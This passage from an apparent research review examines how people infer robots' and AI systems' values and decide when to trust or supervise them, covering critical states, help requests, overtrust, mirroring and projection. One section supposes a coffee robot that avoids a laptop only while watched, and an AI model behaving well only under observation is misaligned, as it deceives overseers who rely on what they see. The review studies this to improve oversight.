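Similarity mattered about as much for AI advisers as for human ones on questions of fact, but it mattered less for AI advisers on questions of values. Li and Xu suggest that questions of values remind people that an AI system has no real values of its own. They warn that people may be least watchful about an AI system's values where those values matter most.

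Surprisingly, similar values make an adviser more attractive even on questions of fact, perhaps because people take agreement as a sign of ability. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people rated a language model as more competent when it shared their opinion. A person could therefore trust a like-minded robot as much for its supposed skill as for its aims.

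Researchers have found similar effects in medical triage, where experts disagree and there is often no single right answer. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) found that how much people trust an AI system and how willing they are to delegate to it depend on how closely it matches the way they make decisions. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports the same pattern from a US military research programme to which the company contributed. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), language-model agents with similar values also tended to rate each other as more trustworthy. That study involved no human participants, and the models may have reproduced descriptions of human friendships in their training data.

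The evidence from physical robots is weaker. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people matched keywords to pictures alongside two talking robot heads. Between rounds, one robot described pictures in terms of human experience, such as how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other commented on things like the pastel colours. People could tell which robot was more aware of values, looked at it more and rated it as more loyal. But they gave both robots the same average rating for care and showed no clear preference for the value-aware robot's suggestions. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested whether a robot seemed aware of values in general, not whether it shared the participant's values.

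### Inferring values or keeping score

People evidently consider an agent's values when a chart shows them, and probably when its advice gives some indication of them. It is less clear whether they infer a robot's values from its behaviour during a shared task, as inverse planning would require. Pusceddu and colleagues cite focus groups in which people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so were unconcerned about it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of the research, found only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment.

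After each site, Bhat and colleagues asked students to rate their trust on a screen that also displayed the recommendation, the student's choice and whether there had been a threat. They didn't ask what students thought the robot's weights were. Students would probably have trusted the adaptive learner more whether they had worked out the robots' weights or only kept track of the information on the screen. Yuan and colleagues did ask people to estimate their scouts' weights, but those people had little reason to distrust the scouts.

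*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) had people merge repeatedly with a robot competing for the same stretch of road. Median trust was 5 for a robot that yielded, 3 for one that adapted how assertive it was, and 2 for one that always asserted itself. People also learned to exploit the yielding robot. The trust scores have the same ambiguity as before, since people may have concluded that the yielding robot cared about their progress, or they may just have liked getting through first.

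In principle, someone inferring a robot's values should attend to the scan and the advice, while someone counting its successes and failures needs only the result. If the scan shows a 0.3 chance of a threat and the robot advises going without the vehicle, its health weight must be below about 0.77, whether or not a gunman turns out to be inside. The result may reveal something about the robot's skill or luck, but nothing more about its weights.

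Researchers could separate the effect of matching values from the effect of a robot's track record by hiding the results from participants. People might still favour whichever robot agreed with them more often, so each robot would also need to disagree with them equally often. Suppose a participant has a health weight of 0.8 and takes advice from two robots, a cautious one with a health weight of 0.95 and a risk-taking one with a health weight of 0.5. At half the sites, the chance of a threat is 0.1, so the participant would go without the vehicle and only the cautious robot disagrees. At the other half, the chance is 0.6, so the participant would use the vehicle and only the risk-taking robot disagrees. By the end, both robots have disagreed equally often, and neither has a record of success or failure.

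The participant then learns that gunmen in the next district do four times as much damage, and picks one robot as an adviser. At a 0.1 chance of a threat, the participant's own weights now favour the vehicle, which the cautious robot would recommend and the risk-taking robot still would not. Participants with even a rough idea of the robots' priorities should pick the cautious one, whereas those who had only counted successes or agreements would have no reason to prefer either. The researchers should ask for estimates of the robots' weights only after this choice, because the question might prompt people to think about values for the first time.

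## Signals that help people judge when to rely on the robot

People who work beside a robot usually have to decide whether to step in at a given moment, and seldom choose a robot adviser for a whole mission. Most research on signals that help with this decision concerns the robot's abilities. One study concerns what people think a robot is there to do, and none concerns moral values. Critical states depend on a robot's reward weights as well as its skill, so they can also reveal something about its priorities.

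### Why average trust is a poor target

Suppose the coffee robot makes 100 trips a month. It passes too close to the laptop on ten of them and does what its owner wants on the other 90. One owner supervises ten trips picked at random, and another supervises the ten risky ones. Both leave the robot alone 90% of the time, which matches its success rate, and they might give it the same trust rating. But the first owner supervises only one risky trip a month on average, which leaves the laptop at risk on the other nine.

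Many studies of trust cannot show whether people step in on the right occasions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it, for example by counting how often they follow its predictions. This shows only whether people rely less on a worse system.

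Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) raise the same problem with self-driving cars in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle. Sandy Huang also led the earlier study that used chosen examples to teach people a car's priorities, but this one aimed to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take over from it.

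### Two definitions of a critical state

In most situations, several actions lead to much the same result. In a critical state, only a few actions lead to a good one. One way to find these states uses action values. An action's value is the total reward the robot expects if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. A state is critical if:

value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

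The other definition uses the robot's policy, which gives each action a probability. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the actions, and a state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold. In this made-up example, the coffee robot can steer left, go straight, steer right or stop.

| | Open stretch of table | Beside the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.9 | 9, 2, 1, 4 |
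| Best value minus average | 0.1 | 5 |
| Action probabilities | 0.25 each | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |

With thresholds of 1 for the values and 1 bit for the entropy, both definitions pick out only the state beside the laptop.

The entropy definition works only if the robot acts randomly when its choice makes little difference. Many training methods produce a robot that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a method that rewards a policy for randomness as well as for doing the task. They still found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

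Both definitions use the robot's own calculations. If the coffee robot's reward function has no term for the laptop, all four actions will have similar values when the robot is beside the laptop, and that state won't count as critical. An owner who asked to see the critical states might see a full cup near the edge of the table and a person's arm in the way, and would have to notice that none of the states involved the laptop.

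If the owner does notice, they know when to step in. They can leave the robot alone where its choice doesn't matter to them, and in critical states where they have already seen it act well. They should take over when a situation matters to them but was missing from the robot's critical states.

### What people noticed in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested whether people could draw such conclusions using the video game Pong. A player has to get a paddle to the ball in time, so a state is critical when the ball is close and the paddle is out of place. The 72 participants, recruited online, agreed that only two of six situations were truly critical, then said whether they would take over from a program in each of the six.

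In one of the experiment's six conditions, people learned only that the program won 95% of its games. In the other five, they saw a set of critical states that the researchers had built by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that was not critical (a mild case and a clear one), and one showed the program making the wrong move.

Seeing a wrong move sharply reduced people's trust in the program and their willingness to use it, and made them more likely to think it needed help. A missing or spurious critical state did not significantly lower any of these ratings. People who saw a set with either error took over somewhat more often, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11). The researchers suggest that people gave the program the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple.

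This is discouraging for the laptop's owner, because if the reward function leaves out the laptop, the robot's list of critical states will be missing one. People may need a prompt to look for gaps, such as being asked to list the situations they care about before they see the robot's list.

People also took over when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who saw the correct set took over in a critical situation, although they had seen the program cope with similar ones. But the group that saw the correct set tended to do this less often than people who knew only the win rate.

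### Telling a better driver from a worse one

The main study used two driving programs that had learned to steer through slower traffic on a simulated highway. The better one trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the worse one trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their crash rates were close, partly because a car that can only steer cannot avoid some crashes. But the worse program failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle.

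The researchers chose what to show by recording 10,000 time steps of each program's driving and keeping the most critical 10%. Many of these states looked alike, so the researchers sorted them into ten groups and showed the most critical state from each.

Sixty people took part in three groups of 20. One group saw critical states, another watched a minute of driving, and the third saw the program act in random situations. Everyone saw both programs and rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

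Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse program than from the better one. They also gave the better program higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over, whichever program was driving. This avoids unnecessary interventions with the better program but could be dangerous with the worse one, which failed in two of the seven situations. The main analysis combined all seven, so it shows that people could tell the programs apart, but not that they would take over at the right moments.

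The method is also hard to use, because the user has to know the task well and guess from ten examples which other states are critical for the robot. Huang and colleagues don't settle what to do when a program performs well but its critical states make no sense. They suspect that such a program will fail in situations unlike its training, and that people should not trust it.

### Robots that say what they can't do

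A robot can also tell people about a limit directly. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, studied a wheeled robot that guides visitors through a building but can't press lift buttons. Each of 364 people watched one of four 90-second videos. In one, the robot stated its limitations when it asked for help, such as being unable to reach the buttons. In another, it stated its intentions, such as calling the lift. A third video included both kinds of statement, and the fourth included neither.

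| | Without limitations | With limitations |
|---|---|---|
| How unclear people found the requests | 3.52 | 1.87 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.24 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to use it | 4.26 | 4.57 |

Neither stating the robot's intentions nor stating its limitations changed trust significantly. People liked the robot slightly more when it stated its intentions, but its requests were less clear if it didn't also state its limitations. The visitor needed to know why the robot couldn't press the button itself, and "to call the lift" doesn't explain that.

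The robot's wording was also friendlier when it stated limitations. It told the visitor it was good they were there to help, which may account for some of the liking. People seemed more willing to use the robot because of this liking rather than because of clarity. The study shows that admitting a limit needn't put people off, but it didn't test whether this improves their judgment, since nobody had to decide when to rely on the robot.

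### Motion that shows what a robot is trying to do

A robot that can't lift a cup may stop with its hand on it. A person watching can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the software has crashed or the robot is waiting for permission. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed a motion that makes the goal and the obstacle clear. Since the hand is stuck, the robot moves its elbow, shoulder and base the way the hand would have moved. To show that it is trying to lift a cup, it keeps hold of the cup and raises its elbow.

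The planner scores the movement of each body part by:

length of the hand's intended movement × length of the body part's movement × (cosine of the angle between them)ᵏ

The number k sets how much a movement's direction matters compared with its size. Suppose the hand should have gone up 10 cm. If the elbow rises 10 cm, the movement scores 100 for any k. If the elbow moves 15 cm at 45 degrees to the vertical, the movement scores 106 with k = 1 but only 53 with k = 3. With k = 1, the planner would choose the larger, more confusing movement. The researchers used k = 3 in their studies with people.

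In preliminary studies, people found the goal and the obstacle clearest when the robot made a fast attempt, returned more slowly and repeated the sequence. In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. When the robot used this motion, 95% picked the correct goal, compared with 60% when it just repeated the failed action. They also ranked the true cause higher among five options, with an average rank of 1.98 instead of 3.02.

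People then compared the two robots and rated the expressive one more trustworthy and a better teammate. The robots were equally unable to do the task, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in ability. A person might still reasonably prefer a teammate whose problem they can see and help with.

This kind of motion helps an observer distinguish inability from other reasons for stopping, but it works only when the robot can't move its hand as intended. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express a failure of perception. For example, a coffee robot that hasn't detected the laptop can't signal the failure because it has no information that anything is wrong.

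### Asking for help at the right time

A robot can also signal its limits as they arise by asking for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could set a waypoint when it got into trouble, but they also had to check photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned program.

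The rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned program, trained on simulated missions, also factored in whether the robot was likely to recover by itself and whether human help was likely to improve matters.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
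| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned program did significantly better than the rules on all of these measures except trust, which did not differ significantly between the three sessions. Average trust was highest with the fixed rules, so a designer who chose a system on that basis would have ended up with a team that explored less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the rules because the alerts came when the robot had visibly stopped.

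People supervising a robot without alerts also tend to step in when progress stalls, as eight people did in *Q-OIL* (2026) while watching simulated robots learn three tasks. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action only 52% to 70% of the time, depending on the person and task. Because supervisors and alerts both respond to stalled progress, they may miss the same problem. A coffee robot that sweeps past the laptop is making good progress, so it would not ask for help and its owner might not think to step in.

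### Displays and warnings during the task

The robot can instead display its current goal all the time. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* with 25 people using shared autonomy, where a robot arm infers its target from the person's joystick movements. In some trials, a screen showed a box around the robot's best guess, and in others it showed every possible target with a confidence score. Two other versions gave the same kinds of information through headphones.

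With all four versions, the robot had the right goal for a larger share of the time and changed its guess less often. No version did significantly better than the others on these measures, so the confidence scores had no measurable benefit there. Trust increased significantly only with the single box in a cluttered sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Most people preferred the full display in a simpler shelving task, but nearly half preferred the single box for sorting. One person said they hadn't looked at the numbers during the sorting task.

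*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents' statements of confidence are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It suggests testing whether people judge better when shown estimates based on how consistently and predictably an agent has behaved.

A more ambitious idea is to have a program monitor the person's trust and intervene when it is too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built such a program for a chatbot and tried it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The program compared an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness with an estimate of the person's trust, and displayed a warning when they differed too much. Hidden observers inserted flaws into some of the chatbot's answers and recorded them in the program.

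After 16 of 25 such flaws, the estimate of the person's trust did not change. When the program detected overtrust and showed only a standard warning to check the output, the estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. The estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted an answer, which they could do with growing doubts, so these figures don't prove that they ignored the flaws and warnings. The study also had no comparison group.

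The program's starting point shows again why an average is a poor target. For every task, the program set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the chatbot's score on a broad knowledge test. It therefore classified every person as too distrustful at the start of a session. Its standard response to distrust was to say that the system performs well in general and the person can rely on it. A robot that rarely spills coffee could give the same advice to an owner who was right to worry about the laptop.

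### When people follow a robot they have seen fail

Some signals make a robot look reliable or legitimate whether or not it is. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people each followed a robot to a room, and it guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot, now lit up and pointing with white arms, directed people to an exit at the back of the building, according to *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016). All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had used to enter, which was marked with exit signs.

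Following the robot to a back exit may have been reasonable. But in further trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Several participants said the robot seemed more legitimate because of a large sign that lit up to identify it as an emergency guide. The sign lit up for every participant, so it gave no information about how well the robot could navigate. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

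In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that people in emergencies tend to react to a robot without considering its performance, so laboratory results may not carry over. If so, people need to learn a robot's limits before an emergency. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd when it explained itself. Explanations during an emergency may increase compliance without improving judgment, and greater compliance helps only if the robot is right.

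### A box of cookies as a credential

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, studied what people assume about a robot's purpose. A hidden operator drove a small wheeled robot up to the locked doors of two Harvard student residences, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of a fictional delivery company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

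Almost everyone who met the disguised robot thought it was delivering cookies. People who met the plain one often said they couldn't tell what it was for. A visible purpose evidently made people more willing to help, but anyone could fake that purpose with a box of cookies.

In 15 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. This was only a trend, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, and the first question gives people more reason to mention a bomb. Still, the answers show that people who let a robot in don't always believe it is harmless. Some may have assumed that someone else would deal with the danger.

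### Expressive robots and their mistakes

Gestures and eye contact can also change how people interpret a robot's error. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 young men talk and make decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men but stayed still with others. It sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions.

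*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors reduced trust in both versions of the robot and made people less likely to take its advice. With the expressive version, errors also increased activity in two brain regions involved in handling broken expectations and inferring intentions. Levels of the hormone oxytocin rose too, and people with higher levels trusted the robot less. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* adds that a fall in reported trust was reflected in people's behaviour only with the expressive robot.

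The researchers conclude that people treat a still robot's error as a malfunction and an expressive robot's error as a breach of social rules. If they are right, expressive movements could lead people to blame a robot's intentions for a fault in its software. Brain activity is indirect evidence for their conclusion, because these regions also have other functions. The study also did not test whether either version of the robot helped people tell good advice from bad.

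*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that current robot designs have ways to express warmth and competence, but not to show what a robot can and cannot do. It proposes signals for a robot's limits that are standardized like traffic signals, so that people don't have to learn a new set for each robot. It also recommends that people experience a robot's limits in their first sessions, before they use it unsupervised. Its main concern is overconfidence that develops over many routine handovers, which a single-session experiment cannot detect.

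### The signals compared

| Signal | What it reveals | Best evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | How often the robot succeeds overall | In Pong, people who knew only the win rate tended to take over more than those who saw correct critical states (Huang and colleagues) | Similar averages can hide different weak spots |
| Critical states | Where the robot treats its choice as important, and what it does there | People were more inclined to take over from the worse of two driving programs (Huang and colleagues) | People may not notice a situation that is missing |
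| Stated limitation | Something the robot can't do | Requests for help became much clearer (Cameron and colleagues) | Covers only limits that the designers foresaw |
| Expressive attempt | What the robot is trying to do and what physically stops it | 95% picked the right goal, compared with 60% (Kwon and colleagues) | Can't express a failure to see something |
| Request for help | That the robot is stuck and help is likely to be useful | More area explored with fewer alerts (Jiang and colleagues) | Gives no warning of a mistake that doesn't slow the robot down |
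| Displayed goal | What the robot thinks the person wants | The robot had the right goal more of the time (Belsare and colleagues) | Leaves out what the robot will give up to reach the goal |
| Legible motion | Which goal the robot is heading for | People identified the goal earlier (Dragan and Srinivasa) | A detour made for clarity can look like caution |
| Chosen demonstrations | How the robot trades one aim against another | Tests and remedial lessons reduced regret by 43% (Lee and colleagues) | Go out of date when the weights change |
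| Explanation | The reasons for an action, if they come from the planner | People estimated the scouts' weights more accurately (Yuan and colleagues) | Can sound right without reflecting the planner |
| Sign or branding | The role that someone has given the robot | With a delivery disguise, the share of individuals who let the robot in rose from 19% to 76% (Booth and colleagues) | Is easy to fake, and doesn't depend on performance |
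| Gestures and eye contact | Little about reliability | Errors reduced trust with or without them (Ayaz and colleagues) | May make a malfunction look like bad intent |

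## Where people credit a robot with values it does not have

People can credit a robot with values it doesn't have, sometimes only because it has behaved well, just as a lit-up sign or a box of cookies can persuade them that it has a role it doesn't. The experiments on this mostly concern general impressions of character, such as benevolence, loyalty and honest motives. These experiments come closer to moral values than those on speed and safety, but none compares people's impressions with the weights in a robot's reward function.

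### Why good behaviour may show nothing

Suppose the coffee robot always keeps clear of the laptop while the laptop's owner is in the room. Its reward function may put a high weight on clearance, as the owner would wish. Or the reward function may penalize delays but have no term for the laptop, and the robot has learned that the owner stops it whenever it gets too close. In that case, the robot benefits from cooperating because it avoids delays, but it places no value on the laptop.

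Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the robot shares the owner's values, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the robot merely gains from cooperating. An owner who is 80% sure the robot shares their values puts the odds at 4 to 1. If both kinds of robot always keep clear while the owner is watching, each watched trip has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. After a hundred such trips, the owner should still be 80% sure.

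A trip is informative only if a robot that shares the owner's values would behave differently on it from one that merely gains from cooperating. Suppose that with nobody in the room, the first robot keeps clear 95% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and that the owner checks a recording afterwards.

| What the owner sees | Probability if values are shared | Probability if the robot merely gains | Likelihood ratio | Belief in shared values, starting from 80% |
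|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watched trips, all clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| One unwatched trip, clear | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 95% |
| One unwatched trip, too close | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 20% |

The recording helps only if the robot doesn't treat the camera as a sign that the owner will step in.

Small misjudgements add up quickly. If an owner treats each smooth trip they watch as only slightly favourable evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, they will be 99.8% sure after a hundred trips that the robot shares their values. Nothing will have corrected them, because every trip went as they expected.

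Smooth trips are evidence that a robot is not careless. Suppose the owner begins 72% sure that the robot shares their values, 18% sure that it only gains from cooperating, and 10% sure that it is careless. The trips soon nearly rule out carelessness, which raises the other two probabilities to 80% and 20%. Further smooth trips don't change these probabilities, though the owner could easily expect their confidence to keep growing because the first increase was justified.

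The owner can still rely on the robot while they are in the room, because both kinds of robot keep clear then. The owner's mistake would matter only when they left the room.

### Stated good intentions

A robot can seem well-meaning just by saying it has good intentions. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let in visitors whose credentials it could verify and told the others to return to the security checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal device on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. Different groups saw versions in which the robot's reliability and its stated intentions towards people differed.

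The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy it seemed and how much people trusted it, including their willingness to make themselves vulnerable to it. Its stated intentions reportedly affected only how trustworthy it seemed. People may have accepted that the robot meant well but still used its record to decide whether to make themselves vulnerable to it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, reports that people credited a robot with more benevolence and integrity when its stated intent was self-sacrifice than when it was something else.

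In a later experiment, stated intent did affect trust. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, recruited 340 people online and described a security robot's intent as either benevolent or self-protective. People trusted the benevolent robot more. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on it. This makes sense, because a robot that only carries out orders will do the same thing whatever its intentions.

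Neither experiment shows that people were gullible, because the researchers wrote the descriptions and participants had no more reason to doubt them than readers have to doubt a story's narrator. Outside an experiment, the description comes from a manufacturer, which would probably call its robot benevolent whatever the reward function contained. If so, buyers should give the claim very little weight.

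*Human–Autonomy Teaming* also mentions the view that, because automation has no intentions, people who call it benevolent are judging its designer. A person who thinks this way can treat a robot's kind words like any other promise from a company. But the review suggests that as machines become more autonomous and humanlike, people may start attributing intentions to the machines themselves. They might then trust a scripted sentence as much as they would trust a colleague's word.

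### Displays of values

In an experiment by Pusceddu and colleagues, two talking robot heads followed scripts and differed only in how they described a few pictures. From that difference alone, 14 of the 17 participants picked out the value-aware robot, the one that had connected the pictures to human experience.

Participants also gave that robot credit for qualities it hadn't shown. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated it 4.29 for loyalty and the other robot 3.82. Yet its answers matched their first choices slightly less often, in 52% of trials compared with 54% for the other robot. They also rated it higher for purity, which the questionnaire linked to discipline and spirituality. This difference was smaller and could be due to chance, because the study compared several ratings.

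The display had little effect on what people did. When only the value-aware robot disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched in 2.8% of trials, compared with 1.0% when only the other robot disagreed. The difference was not significant. People seem to have formed an impression of the value-aware robot's character without giving its opinions more weight.

Agreement between the robots had a much larger effect. When both disagreed with the person, the person switched in 22.7% of trials. The two robots were following the same script, so their agreement was no sign that they were right, as it might have been if they were independent. A team of robots that run the same software could mislead people about its values in the same way, because five robots saying they care about the laptop would give its owner no more evidence than one.

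### Mirroring

People tend to like others who resemble them, and a language model can imitate almost anyone. For *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people chatted by text with two versions of a language model. One experiment compared an anxious version with a calm one, and another an extroverted version with an introverted one. These two experiments each recruited 100 people, and the analyses included 89 and 97 of them, respectively.

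In the third experiment, with another 100 people, the researchers tailored both versions to the participant. They measured five of the participant's personality traits on a scale from −2 to 2, then put the scores in one model's prompt and the same scores with the signs reversed in the other's. Someone with 1 for agreeableness and −2 for neuroticism would talk to one model with those scores and another with −1 and 2. For someone near zero on every trait, the two models would be nearly the same.

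After both chats, people rated six statements, such as "I felt that they understood me". Anxious people felt more connected to the anxious model, and extroverts to the extroverted one. In the third experiment, people felt more connected to the model that mirrored their personality than to its opposite. They knew throughout that they were talking to an AI system.

The third result has another possible explanation. The opposite of an agreeable, calm person is a disagreeable, anxious model, so agreeable, calm people may have preferred the model that mirrored them because it was better company. This can't easily explain why a model that talked anxiously appealed more to anxious people. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This may have encouraged them to play along, so their answers don't show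 what they believed about the software.

The experiments measured connection but did not ask participants what the models valued. However, the statement about feeling understood resembles items on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, so mirroring would probably raise scores on that scale too. In the third experiment, the model's resemblance to the participant came entirely from the participant's own questionnaire, so it gave no information about how the model would weigh that person's interests against anything else.

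*People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that mirroring could strengthen people's perception of care, empathy and trust, perhaps even in healthcare. A patient could feel better cared for without receiving better care. A robot can copy someone's manner of speaking without changing its weights, whereas the adaptive robot in Bhat and colleagues' search missions adopted its estimate of the person's weights and acted on them.

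### Projection

People may also assume that a robot wants what they want. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, note that anthropomorphism lets people project what they know about human behaviour onto machines whose inner states are hidden or don't exist. Researchers do not seem to have directly tested whether people project their own values onto robots.

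In two experiments described earlier, people may have projected their own values onto an agent, though both results have other explanations. Some commanders in the Scout Exploration Game may have assumed that the scouts had learned the commander's weights, and some people who received advice about a hostage rescue may have assumed that an agent they trusted shared their values.

In terms of inverse planning, projection means starting with a prior centred on one's own weights. This is often reasonable. An owner who wants to keep a laptop dry can assume that most other owners do too, and that the manufacturer has probably thought of it. Projection becomes a problem when the robot's behaviour is uninformative and the person takes the lack of surprises as confirmation. Two owners with opposite priorities could watch the same robot work on an empty table for a month, and each could end up convinced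 that the robot shares their priorities.

Researchers could test for this by asking people for their own weights on speed and clearance, showing everyone the same robot on a table with no laptop, and asking them to estimate the robot's weights. The robot's behaviour would give no information about clearance, so if people's estimates followed their own weights, the match would have to come from their priors. Those priors might still be sensible guesses about what designers choose. Assigning people their weights at random, as in the scout game, would rule out this explanation, because random weights give no information about a designer's choices. But people might project assigned priorities less readily than their own.

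### A warm manner and a humanlike body

A friendly tone can also make a system seem more like the person using it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot that used the same underlying model throughout but received different instructions. For 58 people, the instructions varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, each across three levels. For the other 57, they varied its affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels).

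The table shows how much the average rating rose on a 7-point scale between the lowest and highest levels.

| What the instructions varied | Human-likeness | Similarity to the participant | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | 0.34 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.32 (lowest to medium) | 0.50 |

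Trust depended mostly on competence, which is reassuring because people could judge the chatbot's competence from its answers. But a few instructions about tone made people feel a full point more similar to the chatbot, which is more worrying. Most of the effect of warmth came between the lowest and medium levels, so a designer could produce most of that effect with a moderately friendly manner.

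Competence also made the chatbot seem more similar to the person. Conversely, people in another study rated a language model as more competent when it shared their opinion. If people confuse ability with similarity, a robot that carries coffee without spilling it may seem to share its owner's priorities. The chatbot study asked about similarity without mentioning values, though, so participants may have been thinking of personality or style.

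A humanlike body may do less than a humanlike manner to make people credit a robot with values. Lebrun and colleagues showed people pictures of five robots, ranging from Jibo, a small tabletop device, to Geminoid, a close copy of a living man. People were more likely to explain a human's behaviour by desires, beliefs or intentions than a robot's, but this likelihood did not differ among the five robots. A still picture leaves out movement and voice, so a humanlike robot in the same room could have a stronger effect.

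### Suspicion of hidden motives

People also make the opposite mistake and assume a robot has bad intentions when it doesn't. Lebrun and colleagues asked 664 people to imagine looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar part of a city. A human or one of five robots pointed out a free space and invited them to park there, and in half the scenarios also offered them $10 to do so.

The money made people less likely to accept the offer. Their average suspicion that the agent had hidden reasons or that something was wrong with the space rose from 3.10 to 4.55 out of 7. Lebrun and colleagues call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs. Once the researchers accounted for the suspicion, the money made the offer slightly more attractive, but the suspicion outweighed this effect.

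The payment also changed how people explained the robots. When a robot offered only the parking space, people more often said that it was following its programming or doing its job. When it added $10, they more often mentioned what it wanted or intended. They seem to have adopted the intentional stance when the robot did something odd that might leave them worse off.

Contrary to their expectation, Lebrun and colleagues found that people were less suspicious of agents they rated as more humanlike overall. The overall rating combined several qualities. People were less suspicious of agents they found sociable or intentional, more suspicious of agents they found disturbing, and slightly more suspicious of those they found lifelike. But they gave these ratings after reading the offer, so a suspicious offer may have made an agent seem less sociable and more disturbing.

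Suspecting a robot of a hidden purpose can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a parking robot with an honest purpose offers money once in 1,000 encounters, while one with a hidden purpose does so once in 20. The offer is then 50 times as likely to come from a given robot if its purpose is hidden, so someone who initially put the chance of a hidden purpose at 2% should raise it to about 50%. The scenario did not specify whether the robot had a hidden purpose, so we cannot tell which participants were wrong.

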